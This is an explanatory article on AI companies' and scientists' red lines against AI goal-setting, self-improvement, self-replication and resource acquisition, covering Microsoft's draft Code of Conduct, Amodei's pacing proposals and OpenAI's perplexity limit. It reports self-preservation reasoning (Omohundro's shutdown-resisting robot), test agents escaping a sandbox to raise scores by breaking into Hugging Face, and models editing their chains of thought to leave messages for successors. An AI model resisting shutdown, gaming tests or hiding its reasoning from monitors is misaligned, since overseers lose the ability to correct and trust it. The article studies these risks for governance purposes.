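# Corporate red lines against AI autonomy, recursive self-improvement and self-replication

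## What are these red lines, and which capabilities do they forbid?

In AI policy, a red line is a limit that a developer, a group or a government says nobody may cross, whatever the benefit. In corporate red lines against AI autonomy, AI companies publicly promise not to build systems that set their own goals, improve themselves, copy themselves, or gather money and computing power without human control. The best-known advocate of these limits is Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind and now runs Microsoft AI, the division that trains Microsoft's own models.

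*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) traces the idea of red lines to humanitarian law, arms control and the ethics of absolute constraints. The treaties against chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel landmines prohibit certain risks outright, whereas most regulation manages risks, as a speed limit does by trading journey time against deaths. One former researcher at a leading AI company, interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". That is about right, because nobody can argue their way around an absolute rule, but the rule also allows no exception when the case for crossing it really is strong. The researchers interviewed were split on whether red lines are a good way to govern AI.

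### Limits on users, on models and on companies

People use "red line" for several different things, and arguments about AI autonomy often go wrong because the speakers mean different ones.

Some limits apply to users. The European Union's AI Act restricts how people may use AI video surveillance, and Microsoft has a code of conduct that every customer of its AI services must follow. Governments know how to enforce rules like these by penalizing people who break them. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that prohibitions on uses were the more common and more strictly enforceable kind in the jurisdictions it covered. About half of them are in binding law, and about half specify a way to detect breaches.

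Other limits apply to how a model behaves, whoever is asking. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025) gives the example of an AI system that must not spy through webcams, even to help with a legitimate request. In September 2026, Microsoft AI published a draft of such rules for its MAI models, which it trains itself, unlike the OpenAI and other models that Microsoft sells. Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026) reports that a model must respect attempts to interrupt, correct or shut it down, and must stay within the tasks, data, tools and spending that a person has authorised. If the only way to finish a task breaks a rule, the model should fail the task, according to Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else*. Microsoft also calls this document a code of conduct, but it is separate from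 the code that binds the company's customers. Microsoft has not yet trained its current models on the draft.

Some red lines are design refusals, which are pledges not to make a certain kind of system, whatever tests of its abilities show. Most laboratories instead promise to add safeguards or halt when a system reaches a set level of tested ability, called a capability threshold. Suleyman came close to a design refusal when he told Bloomberg (2025) that Microsoft won't "continue to develop a system that has the potential to run away from us", but his pledge applies only until the company can prove that the system will remain safe.

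Pledges on autonomy limit either how AI systems behave or what developers may build, and a word or two can change which. The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from a Beijing meeting of Chinese and Western scientists in the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) series, says that AI systems must not "be able to" copy or improve themselves unless people both explicitly approve this and help with it. On power, it says only that no system should "take actions" to increase its influence unduly. A model that could copy itself but never did would therefore break the rule on copying, while a model that could seize power but never did would comply with the rule on power. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign that began at the United Nations in September 2025, lists self-replication among its examples of forbidden behaviours in *Appel mondial à établir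 des lignes rouges pour l’IA*, but the text of that example prohibits developing systems "capable of" it. Limits on capability are harder to enforce, because someone has to establish what a system could not do rather than watch what it does.

### The four capabilities

The pledges mostly concern AI agents. An agent is an AI system that uses tools, such as a web browser or a payment account, to pursue a task over many steps with limited human input. For example, the owner of a small online shop might have an agent that answers customers' emails.

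An agent sets its own goals if, for example, a shop owner asks it to reply to emails and it starts renegotiating prices with suppliers.

In self-improvement, the agent rewrites its own program overnight and retrains itself on the day's correspondence, and the shop opens in the morning with a more capable agent that nobody has tested. The process is recursive self-improvement if each improved version builds a better one with little or no human work in between.

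An example of self-replication is an agent installing a working copy of itself on a computer elsewhere the day before its owner's server contract ends.

In one example of resource acquisition, a shop owner sets aside a small sum for refunds, and the shop's AI agent opens a new account, earns money by doing odd jobs for other shops, and uses the earnings to rent computing power.

All of these stories could happen without malice, and none of the acts is alarming once a person has approved it. An agent that rents a bigger server on its owner's instructions is doing ordinary office work. Every version of the pledge relies mainly on the words "without human control" to separate forbidden acts from acceptable ones.

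No well-known list consists of exactly these four. The IDAIS statement includes copying, improvement and power-seeking but leaves out goal-setting. In Windows Central's *Microsoft’s AI chief warns future systems may need “military-grade intervention”*, Suleyman combines self-improvement, goal-setting, autonomous action and a system's own resources, but leaves out copying. The fullest grouping comes from a closed session in London in December 2025, where The Future Society, a non-profit that co-runs the Global Call, gathered 76 experts from 16 countries. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) records that participants discussed hidden objectives, self-replication, recursive self-improvement and access to money and computing under a single heading, loss of control. These ideas drew notable support, but the organisers do not claim there was consensus.

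Loss of control is one of six subjects that kept coming up at the campaign's workshops, along with weapons of mass destruction, offensive hacking, lethal autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and the safety of children. For most of the others, the worry is largely about what people do with AI, but the four capabilities matter because they affect whether people can still stop a system once it is running.

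### Why these four

The standard argument goes back to *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), a paper by the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro. It concerns systems that choose actions by how well they serve some goal, and Omohundro's example was a chess-playing robot. The robot can't win games if it is switched off, so staying on serves its goal. More computing power would let it search more moves ahead, and money would buy that power. A better program would play better, and a copy on another machine could keep playing if someone unplugged the first. Omohundro argued that, unless its designers took special care, such a robot would resist shutdown, break into other machines to copy itself, and take resources without regard for anyone's safety. It would do these things because they help it win at chess, even though nobody programmed it to do them.

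The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised the point in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) and called it instrumental convergence. Systems with very different final goals would converge on the same means, including survival, greater intelligence, and more resources. Three of the four capabilities match these means. Self-replication is a way to survive, self-improvement is a way to become more intelligent, and resource acquisition is on the list itself. Goal-setting fits less neatly because the argument takes the final goal as given, and Bostrom expected a system to protect that goal from change. But a system can still set itself new goals as means to its final one. An agent that starts earning money because money would help with the emails has done this, and the person who approved its original goal never saw the one it added.

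Omohundro and Bostrom's argument assumes that a system ranks actions by how much they contribute to a goal, looks far enough ahead to see that money and copies of itself would be useful, and has no stronger reason not to seek them. It doesn't apply to a model that reliably gives up when a task would need more access than it has. The gain is also slight for small tasks, since a data centre does little to help book a flight. The argument therefore identifies a pressure, but experiments are needed to show whether a particular model yields to it.

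Another, simpler worry is that someone might build such a system on purpose. Suleyman told Marketplace in *It’s imperative* (2023) that, as the cost of training falls, "somebody is going to take that risk of tinkering and experimenting" with AI that improves itself.

The case against the combination rests on what people can do when a system goes wrong. Suleyman calls his aim containment, which he defined in that interview as always having the ability to slow down or completely stop a technology, at any point in its development or use. Each of the four capabilities takes away one occasion for doing so:

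- A person normally picks the task. A system that sets its own goals removes that choice.
- A developer normally tests a new version before anyone relies on it. Self-improvement can skip the test, or outpace it. The Future Society records the concern that capability jumps could leave no time for the safety cases (structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe) that regulators require in aviation and energy.
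- An operator can normally switch the machine off. After self-replication there are other machines.
- Whoever pays the bills can normally stop paying. A system with its own income doesn't need them to.

With only one of these capabilities, the remaining safeguards still work. Computer worms have copied themselves since the 1980s, but administrators can remove them because a worm doesn't improve itself in response or rent new servers. A self-improving system that runs only on its developer's machines can be switched off. A system with all four capabilities leaves no ordinary way to intervene, which is why Suleyman says that in five to ten years such a system "would require military-grade intervention" to stop. The timeline is his guess, but the argument about combining the capabilities doesn't depend on it.

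### The stage at which a limit applies

A frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models at the time, goes through several stages, and a promise about one stage may not apply to the others.

In training, the developer runs huge amounts of text and other data through a network on thousands of specialised chips, adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the model predicts the data well. The developer then trains it further by rewarding good answers and completed tasks. During testing, which overlaps with training, staff and sometimes outside evaluators measure what the model can do, including things the developer would prefer it couldn't. The company's staff start using the model, often well before its public release, and much of that use is writing code and running experiments for the next model. Finally, the company releases the model through an app or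 a paid connection for other firms' software, or publishes the weights so that anyone can run a copy. Once others have downloaded the weights, the company can't recall them as it could withdraw an app.

The London participants did not always distinguish limits on release from limits that also apply inside the company. They wanted systems with "superhuman persuasion" kept from public release. For self-improvement, they discussed an outright ban on models that update their own weights as they run, even for internal use. The second approach suits this subject better, because an AI system is most likely to help build its successor in the developer's own research department, where a rule about release doesn't apply. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* describes an international debate about having developers show that a model lacks a dangerous capability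 before it reaches the market. By then the model may have been in use inside the company for months.

A company that promises not to build a model with a certain capability may discover that it has already built one, because developers learn much of what a model can do only by testing it after training.

### What a pledge has to survive

A red line on autonomy is worth something if it passes three tests.

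The World Economic Forum piece calls for forbidden behaviours to be well-defined and measurable, and its contributors concede that some of their own candidates fall short. But one participant in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk behind it. For example, the ban on models that update their own weights is fairly precise, but a company could comply with it while its AI systems wrote most of the code for the next model.

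The IDAIS signatories would require developers to demonstrate, by rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proof, that their systems will not cross the red lines. Participants in London doubted that current tools could do this, since a system might behave one way during tests and pursue something else in the background. If only the company can examine a system, outsiders have to rely on the company's account of it.

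Microsoft may find this limit hard to keep while it sells agents. In 2023 Suleyman proposed a test of AI progress in which a person gives a system $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million within a few months by designing a product, negotiating with a manufacturer and selling the goods online. A product that passed would also routinely choose its own intermediate goals and accumulate money. Two years later, when he described Microsoft's experimental shopping agent to Bloomberg, he stressed that it always asks permission before its next action. Each request gives a person the chance to refuse, but it also interrupts the customer, and many customers would pay to avoid that.

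## What has Microsoft's AI leadership said it will not build?

Suleyman held this position before he joined Microsoft. In 2023, when he ran the start-up Inflection AI, he called on developers to rule out recursive self-improvement. He also said that he saw no evidence of a runaway trajectory in AI, so his call was a precaution.

By 2025, Suleyman was warning about a system that might exist in five to ten years and call for "military-grade intervention." He also had more influence over what would be built, having joined Microsoft after it acquired Inflection's staff and intellectual property. NDTV Profit's *You Can’t Steer Something You Can’t Control, Says Microsoft AI CEO* (2026) notes that Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI had restricted its own work on the most advanced AI until the two companies revised the terms in October 2025. After that, Microsoft could build the kind of system he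 had been warning about, and he had to explain what it would build instead.

### Humanist superintelligence

In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, published on 6 November 2025, Suleyman announced a Microsoft team to build what he called humanist superintelligence. Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds human performance at every task. Suleyman's version would be a series of systems that are "problem-oriented and tend towards the domain specific", with "real restrictions on autonomy".

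Suleyman reasons that a superintelligence able to learn how to learn would probably keep improving. People would then have to contain it and align it (make its behaviour fit human intentions and interests) "constantly, in perpetuity", because a check before release would soon be out of date. Every laboratory, start-up and government would have to do the same, and some people would be trying to do harm. He writes that no developer, safety researcher or policy expert he has met has a reassuring answer to how anyone could guarantee safety under these conditions, and he invites rebuttals. He therefore prefers narrower systems, which he expects to pose "less severe alignment or containment challenges".

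Suleyman argues for building something else first, which isn't yet a refusal. The essay lists no forbidden capabilities and doesn't use the phrase "red line". Its firmest statement is that "we are not building a superintelligence at any cost, with no limits", and Suleyman says only that he hopes the narrower route will be safe.

Much depends on how narrow the systems are, and his three examples differ a good deal. Medical diagnosis is the narrowest, because a diagnostic tool's job has fairly clear limits. Microsoft's MAI-DxO system solved 85% of a set of very hard published cases, against about 20% for the best human doctors. Clean energy is less narrow, since he expects AI to help run supply chains and deploy new discoveries as well as make them. The third example is an AI companion for everyone, to help people "learn, act, be productive and feel supported". That is about as general as a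 product can be, so its safety has to come from the restrictions on autonomy.

He was blunter in interviews. According to Briefly's *Microsoft's superintelligence plan puts people first*, he told Semafor that humanist superintelligence can't have total autonomy, the capacity to improve itself or the ability to set its own goals. In December 2025, when he gave Bloomberg his promise about systems that might "run away from us", he conceded that his stance was still "novel" in the industry. NDTV Profit also reports that he called containment and alignment "red lines", presumably meaning that he would not go ahead without them.

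### From containment to alignment

On 7 January 2026, Suleyman posted on X that the industry was wrong to put alignment before containment, by which he meant the ability to set boundaries on a system, restrict its agency and enforce those restrictions. "You can't steer something you can't control," he wrote. He said that alignment without such limits amounts to "asking nicely".

On 18 September 2026, he told CNBC that Microsoft was not trying to create "a new silicon species that competes with us for resources" and sets its own goals. Asianet Newsable's *Microsoft AI Chief Warns Giving Artificial Intelligence Sense Of ‘Rights’* reports that he also objected to proposals for legal personhood, which would let an AI system "own assets and buy IP and trade things". He doubted that anyone could control AI that had gone in this direction. If such a system legally owned its money, people would also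 lose the right to cut it off from that money.

In the latest statement, Suleyman told Ina Fried of Axios on 30 November 2026 that "if we can't align it we should not build it". The News International quoted him the next day in *Microsoft executives draw a red line* (2026).

The verb "align" is surprising when compared with the January post. The November wording would allow a system that has been trained to behave well but that its developer could not stop if the training turned out to have failed, which is exactly what the January post warned about. The new wording would also accept a self-improving system if somebody could align it, whereas in 2023 Suleyman wanted developers to rule out recursive self-improvement. He may not have intended either change, since The News International also reports him as saying that companies should stop developing models they cannot reliably control, and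 people often use "align" loosely to cover control as well. Still, the limit depends on one word in an interview, so it is not yet settled.

### The draft Code of Conduct

Microsoft put more of this in writing on 14 September 2026, when it published a first draft of Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (2026). The 37-page draft, which took five to six months to prepare, is a training manual that describes how Microsoft intends MAI models to behave. Its central principle is that people matter more than AI. Сизов (2026), in the Ukrainian account *Microsoft наказує своїм ШІ моделям не зламувати системи та не обманювати людей*, reports that the draft begins with a forecast that superintelligent systems will outperform people at most tasks within a decade.

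The Code takes priority over the policies of the operator (the business that deploys the model in a product), which take priority over the user's instructions. Operators and users can adjust a great deal, but they can't override two groups of rules, which Microsoft calls the Absolute Constraints and the Human Control Requirements.

The Absolute Constraints mainly address human misuse rather than model autonomy. They bar a model from helping with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, offensive hacking, large-scale manipulation, child sexual abuse, malicious deepfakes, mass surveillance of civilians, terrorism and persecution. They allow lawful defensive security work, including finding software flaws and testing code that exploits them. Help Net Security reports that Microsoft expects some authorised organisations, for instance in national security, to need capabilities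 that ordinary settings don't provide.

The limits on autonomy are in the Human Control Requirements. Besides accepting correction and shutdown, an MAI model must not:

- initiate goals independently
- escalate its own access or bypass the restrictions of its environment
- hide traces of its actions from human auditors
- carry on working after its authorisation expires

A model with access to tools should use only the access its task needs. Сизов also reports a broader clause that bars models from using deceptive, self-reinforcing, collusive or similar means to escape control to the point where authorised people or systems can no longer reliably direct, change or shut them down.

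According to the Greek outlet InfoCom's *Η Microsoft δημοσιεύει κώδικα για ανθρώπινη εποπτεία στα μοντέλα AI* (2026), Microsoft will not allow models to communicate in ways people cannot plainly understand. The rule covers a model's chain of thought (the working notes it writes before answering) and messages between agents, so that researchers or automated monitors can follow what a model is doing.

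A model should also fail a task rather than break the Code. Hindustan Times' *‘Never resist correction, shutdown'*, drawing on a Reuters report, explains that a model must treat any violation as a failure, and that Microsoft wants to keep models from going to dangerous lengths to finish a job. The worry is realistic because developers train agents partly by rewarding finished tasks, and an agent trained this way can learn that forbidden shortcuts lead to rewards. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking exercises escaped their sandbox, the closed environment meant to hold them, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, where they obtained information that raised their test scores.

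If Microsoft scores its training the same way, a shortcut that breaks the Code will go unrewarded only if the scorer notices the breach. The rule on failure therefore depends on the rules about readable reasoning and honest action traces.

Microsoft plans to test models against the Code with evaluations covering 15 behaviours. InfoCom describes one scenario about human control, in which a person halts a file transfer and the model must stop without undoing the completed steps unless asked. Microsoft generated the example conversations in the draft with MAI-Thinking-1, one of its own models. They could show whether a model gives the right answer when someone asks it to stop, but they are weak evidence of how an agent would behave after working alone for hours with real access to servers and accounts.

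Microsoft has not trained its current models on the draft, so none of this governs a model yet. The company opened a six-week public consultation, asking among other things where the language is too loose to evaluate and how the rules change when several agents are involved. ITPro's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* reports that Microsoft promised a revised version towards the end of 2026, to guide model development in 2027 and beyond. The press coverage dates from September, so it is unclear whether the revision had appeared by early December.

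### Which of the four capabilities the pledge covers

Suleyman's statements and the Code overlap less than one might expect.

| Capability | Suleyman's statements | Draft Code, as the press describes it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Setting its own goals | Named in 2025 and 2026 | Explicit ban |
| Self-improvement | Named since 2023 | No clause by that name; a partial limit through the ban on self-reinforcing ways to escape control |
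| Self-replication | Not named in the statements above | No clause by that name; an indirect limit through the rules on access and environment |
| Resource acquisition | Named in 2025 and September 2026 | No clause by that name; an indirect limit through authorised scope and minimum access |

The indirect limits still cover some cases. An agent that copied itself to an outside server would normally have to escalate its access or get round a restriction, and either would break the Code. An agent that opened a bank account without being asked would be outside its authorised scope. The Code also rejects legal personhood for AI, which would keep a system from owning what it earned.

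The main gap is self-improvement. The Code would stop a model from improving itself without its developer's knowledge, but it would not stop the developer from directing the improvement. Suppose a Microsoft engineer tells an MAI model to rewrite the training program for its successor, and the successor gets the same instruction a month later. Every step is within the authorised scope, the reasoning is readable, and the model stops when told to. None of the clauses above forbids this, although after enough rounds it could become the loop that Suleyman wanted to rule out in 2023. Such an assignment is plausible, as Microsoft AI already advertises a coding model, MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, that helps engineering teams write software.

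### How far the wording reaches

Suleyman has not settled whether he objects to each capability or only to the combination. He was describing a system with several of them at once when he made the "military-grade" remark, and again on the Silicon Valley Girl podcast, when he called a superintelligence that improves itself, sets its own objectives and operates outside human control "the anti-goal". Speaking to Semafor, however, he ruled out each one separately. If Microsoft refuses only the combination, it can build a system that does most of its AI research so long as people choose the goals. If it refuses any system with "the capacity to self-improve", a strict reader could object even to a good coding model, because writing better training code is a large part of improving an AI system. Microsoft obviously doesn't mean that, but it has not published a definition between the two.

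His words "develop" and "build" cover even work that no customer will ever see, so a company that meant them literally would have to abandon some research projects. The Code instead covers how a finished model behaves. Its reported provisions include safety evaluations and reviews before and after deployment, but no rule requiring Microsoft to halt a training run or keep a model from its own staff. The ban on models escaping control closely follows the definition of "loss of control" in Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), the company's document on dangerous capabilities, and that definition applies to a model "when deployed".

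The Code covers only the models that Microsoft trains itself, not those it hosts for others (Hennis, 2026, *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*). A customer who rents an OpenAI model from Microsoft must still follow Microsoft's rules for customers, but nobody has promised that customer a model trained to accept shutdown on the Code's terms. This matters because Microsoft has relied on OpenAI's technology for years, and its own MAI models are an alternative to it (Hürriyet Daily News, *Microsoft publishes AI code of conduct*). If Suleyman is worried about what AI systems might do in the world, it is odd to exempt some of the most capable ones the company sells. The exemption has a practical reason, since Microsoft can't retrain another company's model, but it could decline to sell one.

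Nobody outside Microsoft has a stated role in deciding when the company has reached a red line. In the November 2025 essay, Suleyman asked how certain anyone can be of keeping control, "and who makes that assessment?", but didn't answer, and the Code doesn't appear to settle the question. The press accounts describe tests and reviews by Microsoft. The clause on losing control refers to authorised people "or systems", so software could oversee an MAI model. That may be unavoidable when thousands of agents are working at once, but it means that "human control" can be several steps removed from a person.

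### Suleyman's reasons, and the replies

Suleyman's strongest reason is the one in his essay, that nobody can yet guarantee the safety of a system that is smarter than its makers and still improving. Events in 2026 gave him more evidence. Financial Express' *Microsoft AI chief backs slower development calls after OpenAI’s ‘Hugging Face’ incident* reports that in the CNBC interview he cited an OpenAI finding that models had altered their own chains of thought to leave messages for future versions of themselves. He said "we don't know why", and he is right to find that serious. If a model can edit its chain of thought, people who read it to supervise the model may be reading text the model wrote for them.

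A critic could cite the same events against Suleyman's ranking of containment over alignment. OpenAI's sandbox was a form of containment, and the agents reached the open internet through a flaw in an internal service for downloading approved software. If a system is good enough at finding flaws, no containment is certain to hold, and safety depends on whether it tries to get out. Suleyman could answer that the sandbox was badly built and that a well-behaved agent doesn't excuse poor containment. I still expect most engineers to want both, and the Code relies on both, though mostly on alignment. Apart from the monitoring, the guardrails and the limits on access, it consists of behaviour that Microsoft intends to train into its models, an approach Suleyman himself described in January as asking nicely.

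Suleyman's public quarrel has been with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic's constitution, which shapes Claude's behavior, treats it as uncertain whether Claude is a "moral patient", a being whose interests count morally. In a September 2026 essay and the interviews around it, Suleyman called this a mistake by thoughtful people with good intentions. Cyprus Mail's *Microsoft AI chief calls out Anthropic’s approach to AI consciousness* (2026) reports his argument that people would struggle to shut down or control a Claude that had learned to think its welfare might matter. He added that Claude's remarks about possible feelings are no evidence of feelings, because its training encourages such remarks.

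The point about evidence is sound, but it applies equally to Microsoft. The draft Code states flatly that MAI models "are not conscious", and a model trained on it will presumably deny having feelings because its training encourages denial. According to ITPro, Microsoft concedes that the science of AI consciousness "is far from settled", which makes Anthropic's uncertain wording more accurate. Microsoft can better defend the rule as a means of control, since it believes a system that imitates consciousness is harder to contain. That is plausible, and experiments could test it. But removing talk of welfare would not solve the older problem of systems resisting shutdown, since Omohundro's chess robot resisted being switched off without any belief about its rights.

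Others welcomed the intervention, including Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, who said in TRT Haber's *Microsoft* that this kind of conversation should happen internationally. She contrasted it with the theatrics of some AI companies, which she said only frighten people.

*Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accused rival chief executives in general of offering slogans, and that Suleyman agreed with him. "If we can't align it we should not build it" could be criticized the same way. Almost everyone in the industry could agree to it, including people who think they can align anything they build. It would rule something out only if Microsoft named the test a system has to pass and said what it would do with a system that failed it.

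## Which other companies and groups have proposed such limits?

Scientists and campaigners have proposed limits for every developer, and they expect governments to enforce them. In 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI also proposed limits, mostly on how fast developers move and what they must show before going further.

### What scientists and campaigners would forbid

The 2024 Beijing statement, whose signatories include the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, has the strictest wording on self-improvement. It bans AI systems from creating new systems of similar or greater ability without both human approval and human assistance. Because it requires assistance, the ban arguably also covers the earlier example of the Microsoft engineer who has each model rewrite the training program for the next, since after a few rounds the engineer may be approving the work without doing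 any of it.

In September 2025, the Global Call for AI Red Lines asked governments to agree on red lines, with a means of enforcing them, by the end of 2026. It left the choice of lines open, so people who disagree about which AI systems are dangerous can all sign it, but it forbids nothing until governments act.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably. The ban would cover systems that a laboratory never releases. But it depends on a system's intelligence, so it matches the four capabilities poorly. It would allow a fairly simple program that copied itself across the internet and rented servers with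 stolen money, and would prohibit a system that only answered questions if that system outdid people at essentially every mental task.

Anthony Aguirre, the physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, wants governments to cap the computing power that developers may use to train and run AI models. His case centres on autonomy (how independently a system acts), which he considers alongside generality (how many kinds of task it can take on) and intelligence (how well it does them). A program that predicts the shapes of proteins is highly capable but narrow, and a chatbot is general but waits for a person to ask the next question. Aguirre worries about systems that match or exceed the best people on all three, because that combination makes humans so effective and would let AI replace them wholesale. He describes the caps as a way to close the gates to such systems and to the superintelligent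 ones beyond them.

Aguirre's scheme resembles Suleyman's preference for narrow systems, and it has the advantage of leaving most useful software alone. Each property comes in degrees, though, so anyone imposing the limit now would have to say how much of each is too much. When Aguirre set out the scheme in 2025, he could describe general systems as needing constant human oversight. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 ran on general-purpose OpenAI models and kept going for four days, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms*.

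### The employees' letter

Days after OpenAI disclosed that attack, staff at the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement with 1,171 signatures. They wrote that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then develop faster than people could understand or control them. Every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, so the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing "the frontier of automated AI development".

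The letter's signatories asked for the ability to slow down but did not ask anyone to use it yet, which helps explain why such senior people signed. *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, from The Decoder, lists Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief AI scientist Shengjia Zhao among them. Microsoft employees signed too. But Joshua Achiam of OpenAI commented that he didn't know what form the tools should take and hoped they wouldn't sprawl. Danny Sawyer of Google called deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but signed because he preferred having a plan to panicking. The letter is therefore good evidence that people inside the companies are worried, but only weak evidence that they would accept any particular limit. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling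 for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the letter and Meta declined to comment.

### Amodei's speed limit

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) went further and gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. Second, a swarm of more capable agents with the same flaws as those in the Hugging Face attack might, within 6 to 12 months, take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

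Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress", and that governments then try to bring in authoritarian states. He added that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He thinks the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the time could barely act or deceive, so researchers could have learned little from them about controlling AI. He thinks researchers can learn more from current models, and that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. This is a reasonable answer to critics of a slowdown, who often ask how the time would be used, though it assumes that lessons from current models will apply to much stronger ones.

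On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a possible law on frontier AI that would put a number on the pace, which the first essay did not do. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he distinguishes AI that assists with development from full recursive self-improvement, in which no human is involved. He called full recursive self-improvement "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do", as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The law would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to advance the next frontier models. A qualified agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the wait for itself, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

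A waiting period limits how often AI models can build their successors. Suppose AI became so good at research that each model could build the next in a day. A 14-day wait would still allow about 24 new models a year, while a 90-day wait would allow four and give people some chance to study each one. The rule doesn't limit how much each model improves on the last, and waiting alone wouldn't bring people back into the research after the 90 days. A company might also avoid the wait by making many small improvements, none of which counted as "much more capable".

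Other parts of the proposed law cover some of this. Regulators could block the training or deployment of models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Amodei prefers this to caps on computing power, but he would let the agency set the thresholds and suggests no values. The law would apply only to frontier companies, but it would cover their internal use of models as well as releases.

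Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that under the 14-day rule Anthropic decides for itself which research is safety work. The boundary is blurry, since training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and a better research assistant. Amodei describes the company's measures as experiments, so Anthropic could drop the 14-day rule without breaking a promise.

### OpenAI's limit on superiority over people

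On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". They argue in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that humans might be unable to control a system vastly beyond their understanding, even if it were perfectly aligned. Suleyman's alignment test from that day would allow such a system.

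Their second principle is that developers should show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. For the first threshold, they would focus on monitorability, meaning how well people can follow what a model is doing. They also wrote that OpenAI "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. A year earlier, the company had said only that nobody should *deploy* superintelligent systems without being able to align and control them (Das, 2025, *Superintelligence can result in catastrophic risks, warns OpenAI*).

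Altman and Brockman would measure progress by perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, at each point, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). If *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, then

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i\right)$$

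If a model gives the four tokens of "your parcel arrives tomorrow" probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, their negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39, 0.69 and 1.39. These average 1.04, and the exponential of 1.04 is about 2.83, which is the model's perplexity on this message. Its average uncertainty is the same as in a choice among 2.83 equally likely options. A better model that gave every token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

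OpenAI reports log-perplexity, which is the average before the exponential. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November, Pachocki gave figures of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began producing groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems. He expects more "transformative capabilities" at around 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to commit to a common limit and not cross it until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's chain of thought.

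A limit of this kind would be good at catching one form of self-improvement, in which AI makes advances in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The score depends on the finished model, so it would register an advance whether people or AI systems made it, and however quickly. Pachocki thinks AI could produce an "avalanche" of such advances as soon as 2027. A cap on computing power like Aguirre's could miss them, because a better method gets more ability out of the same chips. Developers can also compute the score during training, so they could stop a run before anyone used the model.

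A limit on perplexity would capture almost nothing about autonomy. Developers measure perplexity on the base model, before they train it to reason, give it tools or connect it to a bank account. An agent that sets its own goals and a chatbot that only answers questions could share a base model and therefore a score. The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that, in OpenAI's own data, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same, although they are almost three years apart and most of OpenAI's progress in between came from later stages of training. Pachocki concedes that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases a model's abilities without lowering its perplexity. So a company could stop at the limit and still have AI systems go on improving everything that comes after pretraining.

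Nobody knows the lowest possible score on the scale, and Pachocki expects that near that floor, small improvements in the score will mean larger leaps in intelligence. Evenly spaced thresholds would therefore allow larger and larger leaps. The scale also doesn't show where human performance falls, which is a drawback for a limit on how far AI may exceed people.

Comparing companies is also hard because OpenAI's test text is its own internal code, which most rivals can't see. Suleyman committed Microsoft to sharing its results, and the company was able to report a comparable 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model because OpenAI let it use the same test text and both companies split text into tokens the same way.

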